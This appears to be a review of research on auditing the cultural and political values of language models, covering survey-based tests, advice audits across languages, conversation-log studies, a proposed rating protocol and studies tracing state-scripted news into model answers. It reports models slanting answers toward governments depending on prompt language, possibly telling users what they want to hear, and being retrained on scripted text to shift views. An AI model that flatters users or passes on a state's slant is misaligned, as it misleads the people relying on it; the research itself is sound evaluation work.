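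To test extrapolation, the team grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six Hofstede dimensions and checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance, both in human data and when models answered on behalf of each country. So a model or another country may be as individualist as the United States without resembling it in other ways.

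In the steerability test, models were told to answer as a typical person from a named country. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. The human figures are national aggregates, which lie closer together than individuals' answers do, so a real Indonesian, for example, might also do badly on this test.

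### Letting the model decline to choose

A questionnaire with no neutral option can produce a preference that the model would not otherwise express. The best-known dispute about this concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, replying only "A" or "B", and calculated a utility (a score for how strongly the model favours an outcome) from many such choices. For N lives in a given country, they fitted the curve

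U(N) = a ln N + b

and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A weak preference can produce a ratio that extreme. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((difference in b) / a). When a is 1, a rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 in b. When a is 0.1, so that the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, a difference of 0.23 is enough.

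Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pairing of the 11 countries in the original analysis. It chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with that option in the middle, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without it.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They showed the model every pair in both orders, so a model that always replies "A" is scored as indifferent. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders, but it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Its rankings also stayed similar across seven languages, several wordings and several sets of labels. Khan and colleagues used both orders too, so a habit of choosing "A" cannot easily explain the hierarchy they found on the four-point scale.

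Both results can be right if GPT-4o has a slight lean that shows only when it has to choose. The version with a neutral option is more relevant to studying advice to users, because an assistant can tell a user that it depends. Forced choice is closer to software that must rank job applicants. Many models use a neutral option when they have one. A different 2026 paper titled *Mind the Gap*, on stated and revealed preferences, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they did so on 48.2% to 100% of the stated-preference questions, depending on the model.

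### The noise-to-signal ratio

In their 2026 rerun of the map study, Nguyen and Ahmad tried to express the problem as one number. They put the ten map questions to twelve models under 30 prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen") with three tones. The standard tone just introduces the question, the friendly one invites honest thoughts, and the combative one demands a direct answer. They also repeated one prompt ten times to measure chance variation. For each model and question, they calculated

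NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across the ten repeats, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. If the ratio is above 1, a single run of the survey cannot reliably distinguish the model from the average of the group.

Refusals left 117 usable combinations of model and question. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42%). It did so on six of ten questions for GPT-4o but only two for GPT-4o-mini, so a larger model is not always steadier. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11 units.

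Most of the twelve models are small or old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a ratio above 1 on only one question, but 25 of the 29 alternative prompts changed its rating of how justifiable homosexuality is. The standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of these were modest changes rather than reversals of opinion.

The figure of 42% depends on how the two kinds of noise are put together. Suppose the seed noise is 0.4, the prompt noise is 0.9 and the spread between models is 1.0. Adding the noises gives a ratio of 1.3, which fails the test. But independent errors partly cancel, so the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

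√(0.4² + 0.9²) / 1.0 = 0.98

This narrowly passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition because it gives an upper limit on the noise. That is cautious for showing that a measurement is reliable, but not for showing that it is unreliable. Applying the square-root formula to their published figures leaves about 37 of the 117 combinations (32%) above 1.

The ratio also describes a single answer, whereas an audit can average many. In the example, averaging one answer from each of 30 wordings would reduce the noise from 0.98 to about 0.18 (0.98 / √30), if the wordings are a fair sample of how people might ask. Averaging does not remove a consistent shift, such as the one towards self-expression and secular values that the friendly and combative tones both produced on average. *Measuring the Machine* treats variation in answers as evidence that an answer depends on the interaction, not as noise around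 a fixed inner state. On that view, a tester should use the wordings that real users type.

Some of the highest ratios have more to do with refusals. The highest, 5.56, is for the Arabic-oriented AceGPT-7B on abortion, where it gave usable answers in only 5 of the 10 repeats and with only 9 of the 30 prompts. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the survey's question about God with one about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused the original. The new wording made this question the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

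### Ranking models and detecting a shared lean

σ_culture measures only how much the models differ from one another, so it shrinks as they become more alike. Despite its name, it contains no human data. Suppose twelve models all rate the justifiability of divorce at about 9 out of 10, with a spread of 0.2 and noise of 0.3. The ratio of noise to spread is 1.5, so nobody can tell which model is the most permissive. But if people in some country give an average rating of 4, every model is about 5 points away from that average, which is more than 16 times the noise.

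The criticism therefore applies strongly to rankings of models and to claims that a particular model is closest to Finland rather than the Netherlands, but much less to the shared Western lean that Nguyen and Ahmad replicated.

Even a lean that many models share can be an artefact. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put questions from a US census survey to 43 models. Once they randomised the order of the options, the models' answers moved closer to an even spread across them, so the models seemed to resemble whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Something similar could happen in surveys of values. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 10 average 5.5, which looks permissive beside a country where most people call homosexuality never justifiable.

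Random answering cannot explain the newer results, though, because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time they gave a usable answer. The prompts are a more serious concern. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English and told every model to answer as a human being, and they warn that the lean may partly reflect this procedure. But Haslett and colleagues found a lean towards Americans when they asked in Chinese, and Wightman and colleagues found models closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians without any system prompt. One quirk of prompting is unlikely to have produced all three results.

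A model can also give steady answers that don't resemble people's. Qwen2.5-3B never exceeded a ratio of 1, but its position was so far towards secular values that it was above the top edge of the plotted map. Libovický also checked whether answers to different questions go together as they do in people, for instance whether support for a bigger role for religion goes with traditional views on motherhood. On this measure, the Mistral setup that best matched American averages was 1.62 from Americans, while no two countries in the study were more than 0.95 apart.

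### What a credible audit should report

- The exact model version, the dates of testing, the temperature and the full text of every prompt, including any system prompt. Providers can change a model without changing its name.
- The number of samples per question and how much the answers varied. About 100 is a reasonable starting point, and more if the study compares whole distributions.
- Results for several wordings, including the survey's own, and for more than one tone. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, which stops a tester from choosing the wording that gives the most striking result.
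- Results with the options in both orders, and with and without a neutral option.
- The number of usable answers for each question, alongside the refusal rate.
- A margin of error around each score or map position, the formula used to combine the sources of noise, and how often the nearest country changes when the tester draws a new set of samples and wordings.
- The noise compared with the gap between the human populations in question. The spread between models is the right comparison only for ranking models.
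- The scores that a random answerer and one that always picks the midpoint would get, along with the distances between real countries on the same measure.
- Results in the languages of the countries that the conclusion covers. An English-only test cannot show what an Indonesian user gets in Indonesian.

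## Testing the advice an assistant gives in ordinary use

People who ask a chatbot about divorce usually describe a marriage and ask whether to leave it. Few ask it to rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, as a survey would. Such a dilemma involves several competing values, such as duty to parents, the welfare of children and the user's own unhappiness, whereas a survey item usually measures one value at a time. A model could strongly agree with a survey statement that people should make their parents proud and still advise a failing student to drop the degree those parents chose.

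Survey answers predict such judgements poorly even in people. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then had them rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. The questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be a little stronger, because an AI model sorted the situational values into Schwartz's categories, and its errors would push the figure towards 50%. Priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and justice, but on personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times as much weight.

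The most direct check on a model is to pose the same item once as a survey question and once as a request for advice. Pourdavood's *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* tests Claude Sonnet this way on 55 World Values Survey items, so any difference between the two sets of answers cannot come from the choice of topics. A model's answers about governments and leaders, or the countries it picks as examples, may lean differently from its advice and need separate tests.

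### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested the advice of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first quarter of 2026. All three now have successors. The ten dilemmas concern:

- quitting a degree that the user's parents chose and paid for
- keeping a job after marriage against a husband's wishes
- challenging a manager
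- accepting an arranged match
- leaving an unhappy marriage
- moving abroad as the eldest child of ageing parents
- seeing a therapist despite the family's shame
- missing a religious event for work
- questioning a doctor
- reporting a relative who is harming others

Each ends with "What should I do?"

A prompt can reveal the user's country through its language or through a statement, and changing both at once would make it impossible to separate their effects. The audit therefore uses four versions of each prompt. For India, these are English and Hindi, each with and without "I am from India". Comparing the two Hindi versions measures the effect of the statement, and comparing the two versions that name India measures the effect of language. The versions that don't name a country come closest to eliciting a default answer.

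Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores and subtracted the country's average answer to one World Values Survey item, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. A positive difference means the advice looks more individualist than local opinion. Each tested model answered the ten English prompts that named no country, once each, and these replies counted as the American case. The other nine countries had three conditions each, which brought the total to 840 replies, none of them refusals.

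The average gap was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had similar gaps, and Gemini's was smaller (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap, +1.85, and India's was +0.82. Japan's was −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. By topic, the gap was largest for the wife's job (+1.85), the arranged match (+1.78) and the unhappy marriage (+1.44). It was near zero for the religious event and negative (−0.26) for challenging a manager, where the advice was more deferential than the anchors.

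The average scores in the four conditions, before subtracting the anchors, were:

| Prompt language | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

When the local language was used, stating the country lowered the score by 0.20 on average. Scores fell by 0.53 for Mexico, 0.45 for China and 0.40 for Nigeria (where the local language in this test is English), but rose by 0.17 for Brazil. Hindi was the only language that had a large effect by itself. With no country stated, the average score was 3.15 in Hindi and at least 3.90 in every other language.

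When the prompt named the country, the language of the prompt hardly mattered. Claude's replies were 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's were 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly. Jeripity Venkata treats the opposite shifts as a real divergence between Claude and Gemini, but the p-values are 0.017 and 0.034, and neither is clearly below the 0.0167 threshold required by a correction for three tests.

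### A survey scale and a judge's scale

The gap of +0.76 comes from comparing two different scales as if they were the same, though they may not be equivalent. A judge's score of 4 means fairly individualist advice, whereas an anchor of 4 means that a country's average answer to one survey question lies three quarters of the way along some range.

Jeripity Venkata describes the ends of the range as the ends of the survey's own response scale, but they are more likely the lowest and highest country averages on each item, which would exaggerate the differences between countries. If the description were right, Nigeria's anchor of exactly 1.00 on the item labelled "divorce" would require every Nigerian respondent to have given the same extreme answer. Japan's anchor is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas. No reply can score above 5, so Japan's gap on those four cannot be positive, and the Japanese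 reversal is partly built into the benchmark.

The choice of survey items is a bigger problem. The audit uses one item on authority for the dilemmas about quitting a degree, challenging a manager and questioning a doctor, and an item on the importance of religion for the dilemma about seeing a therapist. When GPT-4o matched dilemmas to items independently, its matches differed from the audit's on three of the ten. The item numbers may also be wrong. The audit gives divorce as Q45, but *Measuring the Machine* lists a question about greater respect for authority immediately before Q46, which suggests that Q45 is that question. If so, the audit compared advice about marriage with opinions about authority. Anyone reusing these items should check every number against the official questionnaire.

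Overall, Japan scores higher on individualism (4.07) than the United States (3.52), partly because the anchors count low religiosity as individualism. The Inglehart–Welzel map mostly puts religiosity and individualism on separate axes.

Subtracting the American gap from each of the other countries' gaps can roughly correct for a mismatch between the scales. This removes the error if the judges or the rescaling inflate every gap equally. The figures below are recalculated from the audit's rounded tables, so they can differ from the published gaps by 0.01 or 0.02.

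| Country | Average anchor | Average reply | Gap | Gap minus the American gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 | +1.21 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 | +0.55 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.16 | +0.51 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 | +0.24 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 | +0.17 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.70 | +0.05 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 | 0 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 | −0.11 |
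| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 | −0.48 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 | −1.08 |

India's gap is the fifth largest, although the paper says that it and Nigeria's are the largest. More importantly, the advice also scored well above the anchors for Americans. The average gap in the other nine countries exceeds the American one by just 0.12, or by 0.26 if we count only replies to prompts that named no country. Most of the +0.76 is therefore not evidence that the models favour American norms over other people's. The models may be more individualist than almost everyone, or the scales may not match.

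The two AI judges' scores correlate at 0.575. If the judges are equally reliable, their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.575 / (1 + 0.575), or about 0.73, which is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of replies. But a correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, which affects the size of the gap.

The judges also knew the user's country and did not see the dilemma. The Nigerian data allow a check on whether knowing the country affected the scores. The study ran the same ten English prompts, which named no country, once as the American case and again as Nigeria's local-language condition, so the judges scored replies to them under both country names. The averages were 4.23 and 4.17, so the name seems to have made little difference.

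The dilemmas may favour an individualist score. Most of the narrators already know what they want, and their families want something else. The student feels "suffocated every day", and the person with anxiety says, "I feel I genuinely need help." A model that tends to side with the user would look individualist even if it had no preference for individualism in family matters. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by adding dilemmas that reverse the conflict, such as one in which the narrator wants to move home to care for ageing parents while friends and a spouse urge them to put their career first.

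The main significance test treats the 840 replies as independent, although they respond to only ten dilemmas. Ignoring such clustering usually makes a result look more certain than it is, though Jeripity Venkata argues that it makes this test conservative. Allowing for the clustering lowers the test statistic for Claude from 10.8 to between 3.9 and 6.8, which is still significant.

The most reliable findings come from comparing replies with each other, which does not require the anchors. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives average scores of about 4.3 for the wife's job, 4.2 for the arranged match and 3.1 for challenging a manager. So the models gave more individualist advice on marriage than on that one workplace problem. The lower workplace score may reflect prudence rather than deference to managers, because the narrator says that speaking up could seriously damage their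 career. Stating a country changes the advice in several cases. Nigeria's gap is probably in the right direction but the wrong size. Ranking the other countries and explaining the Japanese result require a better benchmark.

*CCD-Bench* (2025) avoids converting between scales by offering models several culturally grounded answers to the same dilemma. The models tended to choose answers from the Nordic and Germanic groups. This agrees with the map studies, which placed several OpenAI models nearest to northern Europe.

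### English against Chinese

The psychologists Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang tested the effect of language in "Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI" (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025). They used two models that are now old, gpt-4-1106-preview and Baidu's ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205, and ran each measure 100 times in English and 100 in Chinese (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*).

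Some tests measured social orientation, meaning whether the individual or the group comes first. For instance, the models rated statements about loyalty to a group and chose how much two circles representing a person and their relatives or colleagues should overlap. Others measured cognitive style. The models judged whether someone's behaviour came from personality or circumstances, and whether to accept the argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and all things made of plants are healthy. In Chinese, both models chose more overlap, put more weight on circumstances and more often rejected the valid but absurd argument. Lu and Zhang described the effects to Dolan as medium to large.

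MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes one task that resembled real advice, in which researchers asked models which of two slogans an insurance company should use. GPT leaned towards "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese. When the researchers told the models in English to take the role of a Chinese person, the answers shifted towards those given in Chinese.

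Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 items each. Running four items a hundred times shows how much chance affects the answers to those items, but not whether the result would hold for other items. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 items per task and tested eight newer models on them, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Ernie 4.5. They found no overall effect of language in any of the four main experiments, only scattered effects for particular models.

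Sun and Wang's test differed from the original study in three ways. They say that the original team had not released its items or prompt templates, so they adapted new ones from the same psychological scales. They also made the models give reasons, which Khan and colleagues found can change answers a great deal. And in the task on personality and circumstances, their prompts in both languages told the models to answer as an average Chinese person. This tested what language adds once a model has been assigned a nationality, whereas the original study tested language alone. The journal declined to publish the critique, replying that it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions. Overall, the evidence suggests that language affected two older models, but this may not hold for newer ones.

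Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, show why a tester should vary both language and background. In July 2025 they described a friend who had no energy and could not concentrate, and asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 how likely they would be to recommend a therapist, from 0 to 100. ChatGPT-4o averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and the background they assigned to the model made no significant difference. For DeepSeek-V3, both mattered, as these averages implied by the published figures show:

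| Prompt language | American background | Chinese background |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.9 | 67.1 |
| Chinese | 56.2 | 36.0 |

A test only in English would have measured a 6-point effect of background, while a test only in Chinese would have measured a 20-point effect. The study covers only one friend with one problem, and it uses scores out of 100 rather than written advice.

The language of the prompt can also affect how good the advice is. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 culturally neutral requests for advice, modelled on real ones, and put them to five small and medium-sized models, including Qwen3-14B and Aya 32B, in six languages. An AI judge scored the replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, they translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi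 replies into English. The replies originally written in English still scored higher. In a second test, they translated all the replies into English, and the judge could usually match them to the culture of the original language. This shows that the replies contained local context, but not that they reflected local values, since a reply can mention rupees and joint families and still tell the user to put themselves first.

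### What real conversations add

Unlike test prompts, logs show what people actually ask an assistant and how it replies. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each reply, with a value defined as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide the reply. For example, if a user complains about a poorly fitting job and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

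This produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were about service, led by helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%). "Healthy boundaries" was disproportionately common in relationship advice, which resembles what Barkin's Indonesian friend heard from ChatGPT. The published results do not compare countries, so they cannot show whether Indonesians get this advice as often as Americans do. The label also covers very different advice, from cutting off a relative to asking one to knock before coming in.

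Logs also show how an assistant responds to values that users bring up. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. If it responds to family duty in the same way, users who mention that this duty is important may often get advice that builds on it. A test that presents a dilemma in a single message, without mentioning that value, would then overstate the mismatch. *CultureConverse* (2026) tries to address this by simulating users who seek help over several turns and reveal only some of their circumstances.

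People in different countries ask different things in different ways, so differences between the replies in conversation logs may come from the users. Anthropic's next study, *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, tried to adjust for this. It covers 309,815 conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, drawn equally from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, and then reduced 339 values to four axes.

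Claude's responses varied most between languages on the axis from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more humour and praise, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic points out that someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan may form a better impression of the plan than someone who asks in Russian.

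None of the four axes measures individualism, and a warm reply can recommend either leaving a marriage or saving it. The axes also account for only about 15% of the variation left after the controls. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so a Claude model was again grading Claude's replies. The team checked the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias. The controlled figures show what Claude adds when requests are similar. Estimating what Hindi speakers actually receive also requires the uncontrolled figures.

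Few outsiders can repeat such work. Public logs exist, but *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) reports that in one large collection, WildChat, 53.7% of queries are in English and over 40% of users' IP addresses are in Western countries. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. A similar arrangement could let outside researchers break down family advice by country.

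### A scoring protocol with human raters

The following protocol addresses the main faults above. Its central change is to give residents and models the same dilemmas, which puts both on the same scale.

1. **Take the dilemmas from life.** Start from requests that people really make. In spring 2026, Anthropic used a classifier to find personal guidance among about 639,000 conversations. Then have residents of each country discard any that seem implausible there, as Yao and colleagues did. Thirty dilemmas are a sensible minimum, each with a mirror image in which the narrator wants the opposite.

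2. **Ask residents what the person should do.** Write five answers for each dilemma, from "do what the family wants" to "do what you want", with a workable compromise in the middle. Recruit people of different ages, regions and levels of education. Ask separately what they would advise and what they think their community expects, because Yao and colleagues found that the two differ.

3. **Generate the replies.** Use all four combinations of language and stated country for every country, including the United States and at least one other Western country, with professional translation and several samples per prompt. Add a version that only hints at the country through names and local details. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) builds conversations this way, and its title gives the reason for including them.

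4. **Hide the model and the condition.** Remove model names and phrases such as "in Nigeria", shuffle the replies, and mix in some by local advice columnists. The language of a reply can still give the condition away, so translate a random portion in each direction and check whether the scores change.

5. **Have at least three residents of the country rate each reply.** They should see the dilemma and choose which of the five answers the reply comes closest to recommending, with "none of these" as an option. They should rate the quality of the advice separately, so that a clumsy reply in Hindi does not pass for a collectivist one. Nobody should ask them whether a reply sounds Western.

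6. **Report how far the raters agree, country by country.** Krippendorff's alpha is a suitable measure, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If agreement is low on one dilemma, its five answers probably need rewriting.

7. **Use AI judges only to extend the human ratings.** Compare them with the human raters in each country first, and publish the average difference in score as well as the correlation. A judge that scores Nigerian replies half a point too high will create a gap out of nothing.

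8. **Compare each country's gap with the American one.** If M is the average rating of the replies for a country and P is the average of its residents' own answers, the excess gap for country c is

   E = |M_c − P_c| − |M_US − P_US|

A positive E means that the advice is further from local opinion in that country than it is from American opinion in the United States. Researchers should first calculate E for prompts that don't state a country. They should estimate the margin of error by redrawing whole dilemmas at random, because even a thousand replies to the same ten dilemmas don't show how the assistant would advise on others. They should also publish the full spread of residents' answers.

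## Tracing values to training text and state-controlled media

A good test can show that an assistant's advice leans towards one country's norms, but not why. The lean may come from an imbalance in the world's text, from state-controlled media, or from choices a company made in post-training (in some countries because the law required them).

An assistant can lean toward one country's values for several reasons. If the lean comes from an imbalance in the world's text, nobody planned it, and the remedy is to train on a wider range of writing. If it comes from a state's media, someone set out to shape opinion, though perhaps only among readers at home, and developers would need to find that text and filter or label it. If a company chose the lean, the company can explain or reverse it. All three causes can produce the same answer, so reading the answers is not enough to tell them apart.

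The most thorough attempt to isolate one of these causes is *State media control influences large language models* (2026), in which Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies tracing text from Chinese newspapers to chatbots' answers. They measured answers about governments and leaders, a very different subject from family advice, but researchers could adapt much of the method to other values. Waight, Yang and colleagues say that no single study is decisive. The case depends on how many other explanations the six rule out together.

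### Finding scripted text in the training data

Waight and colleagues compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. The first state-media collection has 530,694 newspaper articles that appear to follow scripts from China's central government. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers used cosine similarity to score the overlap in five-word sequences between documents, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% contained copied text.

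About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the copied text.

The paper reports that the 3.1 million matches are about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the matches include passages copied onto any website, while the Wikipedia count includes only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

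This first study shows that scripted writing is common enough in open training data to matter. It cannot show that OpenAI or Anthropic used such text, because outsiders do not know exactly what those companies train on.

The second study looked for traces of the text in commercial models. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it closely reproduced the rest. In January 2025, two Claude models and three GPT models, including GPT-4o, did this for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They reproduced these phrases at least as often as phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text.

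The models had therefore very probably seen state-coordinated writing in training. The percentages do not measure how much, because the team deliberately chose phrases a model would be likely to memorise. A model might also have learned a slogan from an article that quoted it to criticise it.

### Retraining a model on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes what a model tells people, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

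- one trained on scripted news
- one trained on state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- one trained on ordinary Chinese web text, with state-coordinated material removed

The team trained each version on up to 64,000 documents, saving a copy after every 6,400. They gave all the copies the same post-training in English and asked each one 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether the retrained model's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. A score of 50%, with each model's answers chosen equally often, would mean no change.

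After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when questioned in Chinese. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After 64,000 scripted articles, the retrained model answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". The version trained on unscripted state news also answered that China is not an autocracy, but described the system as a hybrid. The version trained on web text still described it as autocratic.

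The comparison texts make this a useful causal test. Without them, the change could have come from training on any Chinese text, or any news about Chinese politics. Scripted news had the largest effect, so the scripting itself seems to matter. But ordinary web text also made the answers more favourable than the original model's, so ordinary Chinese writing could explain part of any difference between a model's Chinese and English answers, although censorship affects that writing too.

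The experiment cannot show how large the effect is in a commercial model. In the scripted version, every added document was state-scripted, whereas about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media. The model was also trained on this text last, and later text tends to have more influence. The 80% figure is the share of comparisons that the retrained model won, so it could reflect many slight shifts rather than a few big ones.

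The effect was strongest when the team asked in Chinese. It also appeared in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less in Korean, in line with how many tokens each shares with the simplified Chinese training text. The team could use this difference between languages to examine commercial models that it could not retrain. If scripted text influences those models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

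### Asking the same question in two languages

The fourth study tested this prediction. In November 2023, the team asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages, then translated each pair of answers into a single language to hide which prompt had produced which answer. Nine research assistants picked the answer more favourable to the country or leader in question. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other subjects, where chance would give 50%.

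In spring 2024 the team extended the test to more models, using AI judges. The Chinese prompt produced the answer more favourable to China in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Claude Opus judged the Claude models and GPT-4o judged the GPT models, so differences between the two companies' models are less reliable than differences within one company's.

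The control questions rule out that the models are simply more positive about everything in Chinese, but the gap could still come from ordinary Chinese opinion, the ratings used in post-training, or a tendency to tell users what they probably want to hear. Chinese prompts also often led to more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but not consistently about Britain or the United States. Patriotism alone would not explain that pattern, though ordinary Chinese views of Beijing's partners might.

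The fifth study used questions from real users, which may differ from those researchers write. The team took 822 prompts from the public chat log WildChat and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The gap appeared again in every commercial model tested, so it does not depend on the researchers' choice of questions. The study provides less evidence about how many people are affected. In the team's sample of Chinese-language political queries from WildChat, half asked for text such as school essays or work documents, and only 30% asked for information or opinions.

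### Comparing 37 countries

In the sixth study, the team checked whether China is a special case. They chose 37 other countries, such as Vietnam, Indonesia and Poland, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Much of the text about a country's politics in that language therefore probably comes from its own media. In early 2025 they gave four GPT and Claude models 6,051 prompts in the national language and in English.

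Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two differed little or the national-language answers were slightly less favourable. To check whether some languages produce more positive answers about any country, the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. The original result also held with other measures of press freedom.

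This is still a correlation. Countries with controlled media differ from the rest in many other ways, including how much text their people put online and how safe it is to complain there. The China studies show how state media could produce the pattern, but the team did not repeat the training experiment for Vietnam or Turkmenistan. This kind of influence is not limited to authoritarian governments. A smaller test, on countries' vaccine schedules, suggested that public health authorities can influence models' answers.

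Waight and colleagues reran the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country audit on the newest models available at publication, and put the results on an interactive companion site. The percentages in the paper come from older models. A rerun that found no gap between languages would not prove that the influence had gone, because a developer could translate every question into one language before the model answers, which would give users the same slant, or lack of one, in every language.

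The Chinese–English comparison would not work well for American influence, because so many countries use English. The retraining experiment is easier to adapt. A researcher could train one copy of an open model on American advice columns, a second on Indian or Nigerian advice in English about the same problems, and a third on general English text. If only the first copy started telling people to set boundaries with their parents, that would be good evidence that American text can cause this lean. It would be weaker evidence about any commercial assistant, for the same reasons as in the Chinese case.

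### Refusing to criticise a government

A model can also favour a government by declining to help its critics. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested for this in March 2026. Its study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), put seven kinds of request about ten jurisdictions to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the jurisdictions actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). All the prompts were in English and came from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

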